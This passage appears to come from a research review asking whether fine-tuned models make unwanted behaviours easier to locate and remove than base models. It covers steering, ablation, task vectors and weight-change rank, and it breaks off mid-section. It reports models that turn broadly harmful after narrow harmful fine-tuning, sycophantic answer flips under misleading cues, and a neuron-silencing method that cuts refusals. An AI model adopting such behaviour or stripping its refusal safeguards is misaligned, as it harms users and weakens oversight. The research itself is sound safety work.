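# Whether fine-tuned or distilled models make undesirable behaviours easier to localise and remove than base models do

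## What the claim says and what would test it

Language models learn some behaviours that their developers do not want, such as flattering users or giving harmful advice. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, try to find the part of the model that produces such a behaviour and switch it off. This plausibly works better when the behaviour came from fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on specialised examples, than when it came from the long initial training on general text.

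*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) shows what success can look like. The team fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open chat model from Google, on 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. They then asked it eight open-ended questions from outside medicine, 30 times each, and had another model grade the replies. Of the 240 replies, 27.5% were coherent and clearly harmful in intent or content. The same model tuned on sound medical advice instead gave no such replies. This spread from narrow bad examples to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. The team next subtracted a single direction, one that responds to grand, villainous declarations in ordinary text, from the model's internal activity at one layer. The harmful share fell to 0.42%, or one reply in 240, and the incoherent share fell from 7.08%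 to 5.83%.

That result doesn't include a comparison with an untuned model, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning made the job easy. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) gives the usual reason for thinking it did: fine-tuning uses far less compute than the initial training and makes more targeted changes, so those changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. This argument is about understanding the changes, and removing a behaviour cleanly takes several more steps, each of which could fail.

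### Models and training

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of general text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may carry on with more questions, as a web page might. A tuned model is a base model that has been trained further. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce example answers, while preference-based training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Chat models commonly go through several such stages. OLMo-3 7B, the open model that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference-based training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A base model and a tuned model made from it form a matched pair when they are given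 the same test.

Much experimental fine-tuning, including the medical case above, uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a small addition to it:

W' = W + BA

Here B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so their product has a low rank r (a scaling constant is left out). For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, which matches the width of Gemma 2 9B, a rank of 32 means training about 229,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. The resulting behaviour need not be small and local, however. Vetter and colleagues attached such additions to every attention and feed-forward projection in the network, so even a low-rank change could alter the computation in many places.

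Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The best-known examples are small reasoning models trained on the written-out reasoning of larger ones, but the boundary with ordinary fine-tuning is blurry. The opening case is distillation in a loose sense, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the harmful medical answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that earlier experiments of this kind could be understood as "distilling misalignment" from a badly prompted model into a new one.

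### Directions, steering and ablation

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the residual stream after each layer as the sum of the old residual stream, the output of the attention heads and the output of the feed-forward block. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. The feed-forward block consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern by adding to the residual stream. Because these outputs are summed, researchers can examine how much any single head or neuron contributed.

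A direction is a vector in the space of these activations that researchers associate with a behaviour or concept. The simplest way to get one is the difference in means. Run the model on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that do not, record the residual stream at some layer, and subtract the averages:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Vetter and colleagues instead got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to express the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning.

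Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream h while the model runs:

h' = h + a·v

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the model away from the behaviour. Ablation removes a component from the computation to see what changes. For a direction d of length one, it deletes whatever part of h lies along d:

h' = h − d(d·h)

If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then d·h is 3 and ablation leaves (0, 4). Steering with a fixed a shifts h by the same amount at every token, whether or not the behaviour is active there, and can overshoot. Ablation removes exactly the component along d that is present. Later layers may write that component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fits a direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and then deletes it at all 80 layers. For a head or a neuron, ablation means setting its output to zero or an average value, or replacing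 it with the output from another model.

### Four claims in one

The claim that fine-tuned or distilled models make undesirable behaviours easier to localise and remove has four parts: the behaviour is concentrated in a few components, researchers can find those components more easily than in a base model, removing them eliminates the behaviour, and removing them does less damage to the model's other abilities. An experiment can support one part and count against another.

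Concentration means that a few directions, neurons or heads account for most of the behaviour. One test is to copy selected activations from a tuned model into its base model and measure how much of the new behaviour transfers. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) does this for models tuned into domain specialists and reports that fine-tuning all the weights usually spreads the changes widely, so copying a small set of activations recovers the new skill only approximately. A behaviour can also have a compact representation but depend on a mechanism spread across many components. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines a running value updated step by step under the rules of two eight-element algebraic systems. Under both sets of rules, the value occupied only one or two dimensions out of 3,584. Cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the measured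 updating effect under one set, but no single component accounted for more than 24% under the other.

Localisation, strictly defined, identifies a small part of the model that causes the behaviour. A classifier that detects the behaviour from the model's activations does not show causation because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, information can be decodable from a model that does not use it. Tuned models do have one advantage, which is that researchers can subtract the earlier model's activations from the later one's to see what changed, a practice called model diffing. This advantage comes from having the earlier model and would help even if the behaviour were diffuse. It may also shrink outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues describe their own success as a relatively straightforward case because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, a grader could detect it easily, and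 the fine-tuning was brief and narrow enough for the misaligned representations to be among the most prominent changes.

Locating a behaviour correctly does not guarantee that it can be removed. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) traces sign errors in models' mathematics to sharply defined sites and finds that editing those sites often fails to control the sign. Several layers write the sign along a shared direction, so when an intervention misses some of them, the rest compensate. The medical experiment had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Adding a direction that Vetter and colleagues label "prescriptive gender morality" to a well-behaved Gemma 2 9B produced harmful replies 35% of the time, about as strong an effect as any they found in that model. Subtracting it from the model tuned on bad medical advice still left 11.67% of replies harmful, and incoherence rose to 13.33%,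 so a direction that can produce a behaviour may not be the one a given model uses.

A side effect is any change the intervention causes in other behaviours or abilities. Zhang and colleagues trace many side effects to entanglement, where the direction for a bad behaviour overlaps with the direction for something useful, so changing one also changes the other. Concentration does not prevent this. Wang and colleagues report that several of the ten directions that most strongly control misalignment in GPT-4o respond to sarcasm, fan fiction and scathing reviews. Subtracting one of those could plausibly make the model worse at satire, which an incoherence score would not measure.

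### A test that would settle it

The cleanest test would compare a matched pair of models, one base and one fine-tuned or distilled, that show the behaviour equally often. Researchers would run the same search on each, using the same layers, number of example texts and amount of computing, then apply the same intervention and measure the same list of other abilities. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) matches its measurements closely, giving Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version identical scenarios, prompts, scoring and judge. It still describes its result as preliminary because it tests only one model family.

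Applying the same intervention to different models is hard because steering strengths are not directly comparable across models. Vetter and colleagues induced misalignment with strengths between 2 and 4 on Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,500 and 8,000 on Gemma 3 27B. Moskvoretskii and colleagues express the strength as a fraction of the typical length of the residual-stream vector in the model they are steering, which lets them compare checkpoints whose activations differ greatly in scale.

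Each intervention also needs a control with a random direction, since any disturbance might remove a fragile behaviour. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, deleting a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one half of the test and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted. Deleting the fitted direction removed the behaviour in all but nine and five cases, respectively. However, a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions tends to overlap with very little, so this control may be too weak. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses a stricter control, a random ablation matched for its effect on coherence. In a model tuned on bad medical advice, that control left broad misalignment near 22%, while ablating the model's own direction cut it from about 21% to about 10%.

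Last, the comparison of side effects has to hold removal constant. Let b be the rate of the behaviour before the intervention and b' the rate after it. The share removed is

R = (b − b') / b

In the opening case R is about 98%. Stronger interventions generally raise R and do more damage, so comparing models at a single setting each is not very informative. Suppose an intervention removes 90% of a behaviour from a tuned model and lowers its score on a mathematics exam by two points, while in the base model it removes 50% and lowers the score by one point. To tell which model's behaviour is easier to remove, we would need to know how many points the base model loses at 90% removal. Alternatively, we can fix the tolerable damage and compare how much of the behaviour is removed. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues both do roughly this, generally looking for the best result that keeps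 incoherent replies at or below 10%.

Some experiments instead compare something a model learned in fine-tuning with something the same model learned in pretraining. This avoids most of the problems of matching two models but adds another, because the two things learned may differ in how often they appeared in training and how much else depends on them.

### Three confounds

A base model may rarely show the behaviour, which leaves little to remove. Suppose it gives harmful replies 1% of the time. A test of 240 replies would then contain no harmful ones about 9% of the time without any intervention, so even a perfect removal would be hard to distinguish from chance. Low rates can also spoil experiments on tuned models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* moved its ablation test to the medical model because a model fully fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaved too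 rarely. Researchers also need examples of a behaviour to find a direction for it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not build directions for the earliest OLMo-3 checkpoints, whose text was incoherent or failed to express the trait. Dumas and colleagues do think that base models probably show behaviours such as sycophancy, with frequencies and triggers that fine-tuning then changes. Researchers can use prompts to bring out such behaviours, but they would then be comparing the removal of a prompt's effect in the base model with the removal of a trained habit in the tuned one.

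Base models are also bad at following instructions, which can lower their scores for reasons unrelated to how they store a behaviour. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) steered seven matched pairs of base and tuned models towards explaining things by analogy. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on analogy quality, fluency and instruction-following, and Xu combined the three with a harmonic mean, which a single low score reduces sharply. The Gemma 2 base models scored about 1.2 on instruction-following whatever Xu did to them. Even with perfect scores for analogy and fluency, that would give an overall mark of only 2.43, while the lowest-scoring tuned model in the comparison reached 3.12. So the Gemma base models could not have matched the tuned ones even if steering had worked flawlessly, and Xu acknowledges that their failure to respond cannot be fully separated from general incapability.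 Moskvoretskii and colleagues reduce this problem by describing a character called Alex who means harm and letting the base model continue the story, rather than ordering it to be evil. However, base and tuned models then no longer receive the same prompt.

The third confound is that the word "base" is used inconsistently. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) compares three misaligned models with a "Base" that is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has already been instruction-tuned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "base model" for starting points such as Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. This usage is natural when the question is what a second round of fine-tuning did, but such experiments compare two tuned models and cannot show that either is easier to work on than a model that has only been pretrained. Even pretrained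 models may have seen instruction data. Xu notes that the makers of Qwen2.5 mixed such data into pretraining, so its base models have already had some of the training that the comparison is supposed to isolate, whereas Gemma 2 keeps the two stages apart. A small gap between a Qwen2.5 base model and its tuned version may therefore mean that fine-tuning matters little, or only that much of that training had already happened during pretraining.

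## Theory and small-model experiments: why fine-tuning might concentrate a behaviour

Fine-tuning might concentrate a behaviour because it changes the weights only slightly. A small change made for one purpose should need only a few directions. If the unwanted behaviour came from that change, it should lie in those directions. A researcher with both the base and tuned models could look for it there, and deleting those directions should do little harm to the model.

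Fine-tuning is usually small in scale. Pretraining data can run to tens of trillions of tokens, according to *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), while Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small model on about five million tokens. Altaf also measured seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the weights had changed by 1% to 13% of their original size. Specialist coding and mathematics models made from Qwen2.5 are exceptions. They were trained on far more data, and their changes were about as large as the weights themselves.

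### The shape of the weight change

For each weight matrix, the change is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

Any such matrix splits into a sum of simple terms, known as its singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits ΔW, the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix, into a sum of terms σuvᵀ. Each term measures how much of the input lies along v, multiplies that by the strength σ and writes the result along u. The rank of ΔW is the number of terms with non-zero strength. If a matrix that writes to the residual stream changes by a single term, everything the change adds there lies along u, and ablating u removes it. A low-rank ΔW would therefore help with removal. LoRA forces ΔW to have low rank, but full fine-tuning does not.

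Whether ordinary fine-tuning produces a low-rank change anyway depends on how rank is measured. Suppose ΔW has one term of strength 10 and ninety-nine of strength 1. Counting every term with at least 1% of the largest strength gives a rank of 100. Stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest square, gives 199/100, or about 2. Altaf applied both measures to Qwen2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning it on 10,000 instruction examples. The count was 97% of the maximum, compared with 99.6% for random noise. The stable rank was 4.5 times lower than for noise, and the strongest direction held 4.2% of the total squared strength, against 0.6% for noise. So the change had a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the weak ones together held most of the total squared strength. Altaf found the same pattern in all thirteen released pairs in the study.

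The changes were also more concentrated than the pretrained weights. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, their stable rank was about 0.10 of the maximum, against 0.18 for the pretrained weights. This mildly supports the claim. However, a pretrained matrix holds everything the model learned from general text, and any single behaviour might use only a few of its directions.

A compact ΔW may not be much of a guide to the behaviour, either. Altaf trained one model on real human-style preferences and another on the same preferences with a random half reversed, which left nothing to learn. The two weight changes had almost the same stable rank. Training on Wikipedia text with its words shuffled produced the most concentrated change of all. *Behemoth* (2026), which tests edits to a small model trained on synthetic data, found that the change a single edit made to the model's matrices had an effective rank below 40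 out of 256. Allowing only some blocks to change lowered the rank further, in some cases tenfold, and changes of quite different rank led to similar edits. Some of the concentration therefore probably comes from the training procedure.

There is better evidence that the strong directions matter. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the changes from preference training into their sixteen strongest directions and the remainder, then loaded each part into the base model separately. The strong directions accounted for the visible change in behaviour, while the remainder alone left the model close to the base. But training restricted to the strong directions did not recover the full solution, especially on questions unlike the training data. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) found something similar in an image model, where low-rank copies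 of the change never quite matched the original. Deleting the strongest directions might therefore remove most of a behaviour but leave some of it in unusual situations.

Some researchers use these directions to look for what fine-tuning added. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses them to monitor models, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates them into words to search for hidden triggers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports signs of narrow training in the activations as well. But the directions may describe the topic of the training data rather than the behaviour. When *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examined CLIP, a model of images and text, after fine-tuning on photographs of flowers, the strongest directions matched concepts such as "alpine flowers". A model tuned on bad medical advice could likewise yield directions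 for medicine, and deleting those might also remove medical knowledge.

Having both models allows an exact separation at every layer. Nuti and colleagues feed the same residual stream x to the tuned layer and to the corresponding base layer, and write

f_tuned(x) = f_base(x) + [f_tuned(x) − f_base(x)]

The bracketed term is what fine-tuning contributes at that layer. The equation holds for any matched pair of models, so the term may be complex and may contain more than one behaviour. When the team made it 25% larger throughout Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%, which is unlikely to have been the purpose of the fine-tuning. Still, a researcher who wants to remove a behaviour from a base model usually has no earlier model to subtract.

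### Task vectors and the trouble with undoing everything

The bluntest use of the subtraction is to reverse it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, put all of a model's weights into one long list θ and define a task vector as

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

They edit a model by adding a multiple of this vector:

θ_new = θ + λτ

Starting from the base model, λ = 1 gives the tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights away from what the model learned in fine-tuning.

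In their main language experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted a multiple of the resulting task vector from the original model. This reduced the original model's toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Using a random vector of the same size changed neither number. Training the model to predict toxic text badly eliminated toxic outputs but pushed perplexity above ten billion.

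The toxicity in this experiment came from pretraining. Fine-tuning amplified it enough to reveal in which direction to change the weights, and the edit then reduced toxicity in the base model. A fine-tuned copy can therefore help researchers remove a behaviour from a base model, so the two kinds of model may differ less in how easily behaviours can be removed than the theoretical argument suggests.

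When fine-tuning introduced the behaviour, subtracting all of ΔW from the tuned model removes it, because this restores the base model. But it also removes everything else that fine-tuning taught, so a chatbot that flatters its users would lose that habit along with much of its ability to answer questions. Subtracting only part of ΔW also has wide effects. Altaf shrank the entire post-training change in Qwen3-0.6B to about three quarters of its size. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 62.3% to 65.8%, while its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 25.9% to 22.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

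Removing a behaviour more selectively requires separating it from the other changes fine-tuning makes. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic text and compared the resulting task vector with those from seven other tuned versions of the model, trained on unrelated material such as physics books. To isolate the behaviour, they kept only the part of the vector unique to toxicity. On the ToxiGen benchmark, subtracting the whole vector lowered the toxicity score from 79.1 to 73.1 and cut the average on four tests of general ability from 35.9 to 31.5. Subtracting the unique part lowered toxicity to 32.1 and left general ability at 34.2 or 34.7, depending on which toxic dataset they used. On a second benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, subtracting the whole vector lowered toxicity from 51.4 to 17.3, and subtracting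 the unique part lowered it to 5.9. The improvement suggests that ΔW mixes the behaviour with more general effects of fine-tuning.

### Wrappers in small models

The classic experiments on where fine-tuning puts a new behaviour are in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). Jain, Kirk and colleagues used models so small and tasks so simple that they knew what each model had learned before fine-tuning.

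Their main model was a transformer with about three million parameters. They pretrained it on five kinds of task using strings of letters from a synthetic grammar. One task was to count how often a given letter appeared. In the most informative version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about the letter a and 0.1% were about b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

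The model appears to have taken that shortcut. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, it no longer counted a's correctly. Jain and colleagues then searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve its counting of a's and set them to zero. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's, while its accuracy on counting b's fell. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from the residual stream, could still recover the number of a's at most layers, much as in the pretrained model. The pruning shows that a few neurons had kept the model from using this information. The team calls this small addition on top of an old capability a wrapper.

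For a second test, they built a model that counts a's by design, using Tracr, a library that converts a short program directly into transformer weights. After they fine-tuned it to count b's on data with the same kind of shortcut, its attention heads still attended to the a's. Deleting a single weight improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy at counting a's by over 60%.

More training quickly restored the grammar model's ability to count a's. This took 100 to 1,000 steps when b had been common in pretraining and about 3,000 when it had been rare. A comparison model that had only learned to count b's needed about 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. Training the model to give wrong counts for a did not prevent the quick recovery.

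The third set-up was closer to real language. Jain and colleagues pretrained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories, and fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing plot twists. They then retrained these models on stories with twists, alongside a comparison model that had never seen one. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, against 31% for the comparison model. Those figures exaggerate the difference, because four of the six fine-tuned models were still writing twists in 31% to 69% of stories before retraining. The other two give the fairest comparison because they started at 12%, the same as the comparison model. They reached 44% and 56%, so the old capability did return faster.

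These results support part of the claim. Where fine-tuning added a wrapper, researchers could find it and remove it by deleting a few neurons. This helps if the wrapper is the undesirable behaviour. But if the behaviour comes from pretraining and the wrapper suppresses it, as might happen after safety training, then the safeguard is the part that is easy to remove. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could remove it by accident while fine-tuning for something else.

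The experiments also favoured small wrappers. "Add one to the count of a's" is about as simple as a new behaviour could be, and the data were arranged so that it would work. The clearest effects appeared only with a small learning rate and a shortcut of this kind. With the largest learning rate, fine-tuning destroyed the compiled model's original counting mechanism, and further training did not restore it. Harmful advice or flattery probably requires more than a one-step adjustment to something the model already does.

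### Strengthened circuits

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a case where fine-tuning improved an existing skill, entity tracking, in full-size language models. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then has to name the object in one of them. In the base model, Llama-7B, the team identified a circuit (a set of components that work together) of 72 attention heads. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the circuit still reached the full model's accuracy of 66%.

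They then tested the same 72 heads in three tuned versions. In Vicuna-7B, tuned on user conversations, these heads recovered 97% of the model's accuracy. In two versions tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one without, overall accuracy had risen to 82%, and the same heads recovered 89% and 88% of it. Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. When they copied the outputs of only the heads that fetch the object's name from an arithmetic-tuned model into Llama-7B, the base model matched the tuned model's accuracy. These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

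This makes clean removal harder, because ablating the circuit would remove both the improvement and the original skill. The circuits in the two arithmetic models were also larger, with 175 heads each, and roughly contained the original 72. By this measure, fine-tuning had spread the skill over more components.

The result may depend on how well the base model could already do the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks on which base models did poorly. Fine-tuning left the components in the circuits largely the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. A new behaviour can therefore consist of new connections between existing components. In that case, ablating whole heads or neurons is a crude way to remove the behaviour, because each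 may have other uses.

### Overlap with useful features

The damage from sharing can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a behaviour lies along a direction d and a useful feature along a direction u, both of length one. Their cosine c = d·u measures the overlap, with 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. When the feature is active with strength s and the behaviour is inactive, the residual stream contains

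h = s·u

Ablating d leaves

h' = s·u − s·c·d

If later layers read the feature by measuring how far the activations extend along u, they now get

u·h' = s − s·c² = s(1 − c²)

So the feature loses a fraction c² of its strength, which is 1% at c = 0.1, 9% at c = 0.3 and 36% at c = 0.6. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, which gives a loss of about 0.03%. Serious damage comes from related directions, such as those for hostility and satire.

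If the behaviour occupies several perpendicular directions, the losses from removing each one add up. Removing ten directions that each have a cosine of 0.1 to the useful feature reduces that feature's strength by 10%, while removing a single direction with a cosine of 0.6 reduces it by 36%. In this example, removing the more concentrated behaviour does more damage. Concentration still helps when the overlaps are similar, because fewer directions have to be removed. Clean removal therefore depends on overlap with useful features as well as on concentration, and a low-rank ΔW doesn't guarantee low overlap.

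Steering can weaken a feature more than ablation does when the overlap is small, because subtracting a·d from the residual stream lowers the readout by a·c, which is proportional to c rather than c². If a equals s, a cosine of 0.1 lowers the readout by 10% instead of 1%. Both calculations assume that later layers respond in proportion to the readout, but real layers may be unaffected by a small reduction or may amplify it.

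### Why a behaviour might spread instead

Ordinary training rewards a model for its outputs and doesn't penalise redundancy. Suppose a behaviour needs a total push of 1 along some direction, and ten layers can each supply part of it. The loss depends only on the sum

w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀

The outputs would be the same whether one layer supplied the whole push or all ten supplied 0.1 each. Gradient descent that starts with every w at zero raises them all equally, because each has the same effect on the loss, and so it ends with the even split. A penalty on the sum of the squared changes would also favour the even split, because that sum is 0.1 when the change is spread evenly and 1 when it is all in one layer. Real layers are not interchangeable, so the split would be uneven in practice, but nothing in this setup favours concentrating the behaviour in one layer. Concentrating it reliably would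 take a training method that imposes sparsity.

Spreading a behaviour across layers hinders some interventions more than others. In the ten-layer example, removing one layer's contribution removes only a tenth of the behaviour, but all ten layers write along the same direction, so ablating that direction throughout the network would still remove all of it. Removal is harder when different layers use different directions. Altaf's measurements allow for this, since the change in every released model had tens to hundreds of directions stronger than any that random noise of the same size would produce.

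Fine-tuning with few examples and few steps may also lead a new behaviour to share features with existing ones, since adjusting an existing feature is likely to be quicker than building a separate one. Jain and colleagues' model relied on its old ability to count a's, and Prakash and colleagues' models relied on an old circuit for tracking objects. Limited training can thus keep ΔW small while tying the behaviour to components that do other work. A researcher would then want to delete the small addition and leave those components intact, which is much easier when comparison with the base model can show which part is new.

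## The same steering or ablation applied to a base model and its tuned version

Researchers can test the claim directly by applying the same intervention to a base model and a tuned version of it. Five studies come close to this, and their results conflict. Steering or ablation worked better in tuned models when the target was explaining by analogy, refusing requests or giving in to misleading hints, but better in base models when it was a topic, toxic language or a social stereotype.

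### A direction for analogies

Xu's seven matched pairs were Gemma 2 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 in three sizes. The behaviour tested was explaining by analogy, a reasonable stand-in for an undesirable behaviour because models can pick it up from ordinary text. Xu took 600 concepts from questions on Reddit and asked each model to explain them, once technically and once with an analogy. Xu computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of prompt at the last token. Xu then asked for technical explanations and added the direction at one layer, chosen separately for each model by searching over all layers.

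This procedure yielded a direction in every base model, which proves little because subtracting two averages almost always leaves some vector. The test is whether adding the vector makes the model produce analogies. The table below gives the combined mark out of 5 for analogy quality, fluency and instruction-following. The base models' marks come from the 100 concepts used in the layer search, and the tuned models' from 300 held-out concepts. The last two columns give the cosine between the base and tuned directions, first for the best-matching pair of layers and then at the layer where Xu steered the tuned model.

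| Model | Base, steered | Tuned, unsteered | Tuned, steered | Highest cosine | Same-layer cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.04 | 3.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.22 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.18 | 3.98 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 2.97 | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.02 | 3.40 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.05 | 2.98 | 3.78 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
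| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.67 | 2.98 | 3.28 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Steering did almost nothing useful in the Gemma 2 base models, whichever layer Xu chose. It worked much better in the Qwen2.5 base models, with Llama 3.1 in between. Xu concludes that pretraining creates the direction and that exposure to instructions connects it to the model's output. On this account, the Qwen2.5 base models respond to steering because their pretraining already included instruction data.

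The marks are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they measure final quality rather than the gain from steering. In six of the seven pairs, the tuned model without steering outscored the base model with it. The clearest case is Llama 3.1, whose tuned version beat its base version by 0.77, although steering added only 0.15 to the tuned model's mark. The two versions of Qwen2.5 14B were the closest match, at 3.05 and 3.14 in the layer search, but that match is also unreliable, because the tuned version reached 3.78 on the held-out concepts. Xu lists Llama 3.1's pretraining as plain next-token prediction, the same as Gemma 2's, so exposure to instructions does not obviously explain why the Llama base model did better.

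Xu also measured how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions, which depends less on the ability to follow instructions. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was between 0.086 and 0.100 at the best layer in the tuned Gemma 2 models, and at most 0.018 at any layer in the base versions. This is the study's best evidence that the direction has little influence in those base models, because steering could still have changed the predictions of a model that was merely bad at answering questions.

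A low KL divergence is also hard to interpret. In the tuned Qwen2.5 32B, it was only 0.004, yet steering raised the score by about 0.3. Xu takes a low value in Gemma 2 to mean that the direction is disconnected from the output, but a low value in Qwen2.5 to mean that the two are already connected and steering only reinforces the connection. KL divergence alone is not enough to decide between these explanations. The length of the vector may also affect the results. Xu multiplied the raw difference between the averages by the steering strength, so steering would have been weaker in a base model whose averages for the two kinds of prompt were close together.

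The cosine similarities between the base and tuned models' directions add little evidence. Xu reports maximum values of 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen2.5, and infers that tuning reorganised the direction in Gemma 2 and preserved it in Qwen2.5. But each maximum is taken over every pairing of a base layer with a tuned layer, which for the 64-layer Qwen2.5 32B means 4,096 pairs. At the steered layer, the base and tuned directions were no more similar in Qwen2.5 than in Gemma 2. Llama 3.1 had the lowest maximum, 0.30, although its base model was easier to steer than any of the Gemma 2 base models.

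Xu tested removal only in the tuned Gemma 2 9B, so the result can't be compared with a base model. Subtracting the direction lowered analogy quality from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that invite analogies. Tuning appeared to help most in the Gemma 2 family, but the tuned Gemma 2 models were also the easiest to damage by steering too strongly. Their scores peaked at a strength of 1 and collapsed at 1.5, while those of the tuned Qwen2.5 models were still rising at 2.

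### Refusals and misleading hints

Refusing harmful requests is a safeguard, so being able to remove it easily is a risk, but it is a useful test case here because tuning creates most of the behaviour. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions, from the Llama and Qwen families and ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In most of the tuned models, silencing a small set of neurons cut refusals by more than half. The text remained varied, and average scores on a general knowledge exam changed by no more than a point. The base models contained similar neurons, but silencing them mostly changed what the models wrote about. Herring and colleagues conclude that the base models already distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and that tuning made this distinction control refusal.

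However, the base models refused only 2% to 35% of the harmful requests before the intervention, so most of them had little refusal to remove. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B provides the fairest test because it refused most often. The intervention cut its refusals from 35.4% to 21.2%, a reduction of about 40%, and cut the tuned version's from 65.7% to 5.1%, a reduction of about 92%. The neurons therefore seemed to influence refusal in that base model, though much less than in the tuned one. The comparison is rough because Herring and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, which a base model may write for other reasons. The base models' text was also more repetitive, but base models often repeat themselves without any intervention.

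Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with the baseline problem better in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The cue might be a user saying that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, or worked examples with wrong answers. They counted a flip whenever a model switched from the right answer to the one the cue suggested. Each reply was a single letter, so rambling or repetitive text could not affect the score. Each base model received the same prompts as its tuned version.

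Four of the five base models hardly ever flipped. Across the whole test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. Qwen2.5 7B was the exception: the base version flipped 5,580 times and the tuned version about 3,680 times. It is the closest these studies come to a matched pair in which both models show the unwanted behaviour often enough to test its removal.

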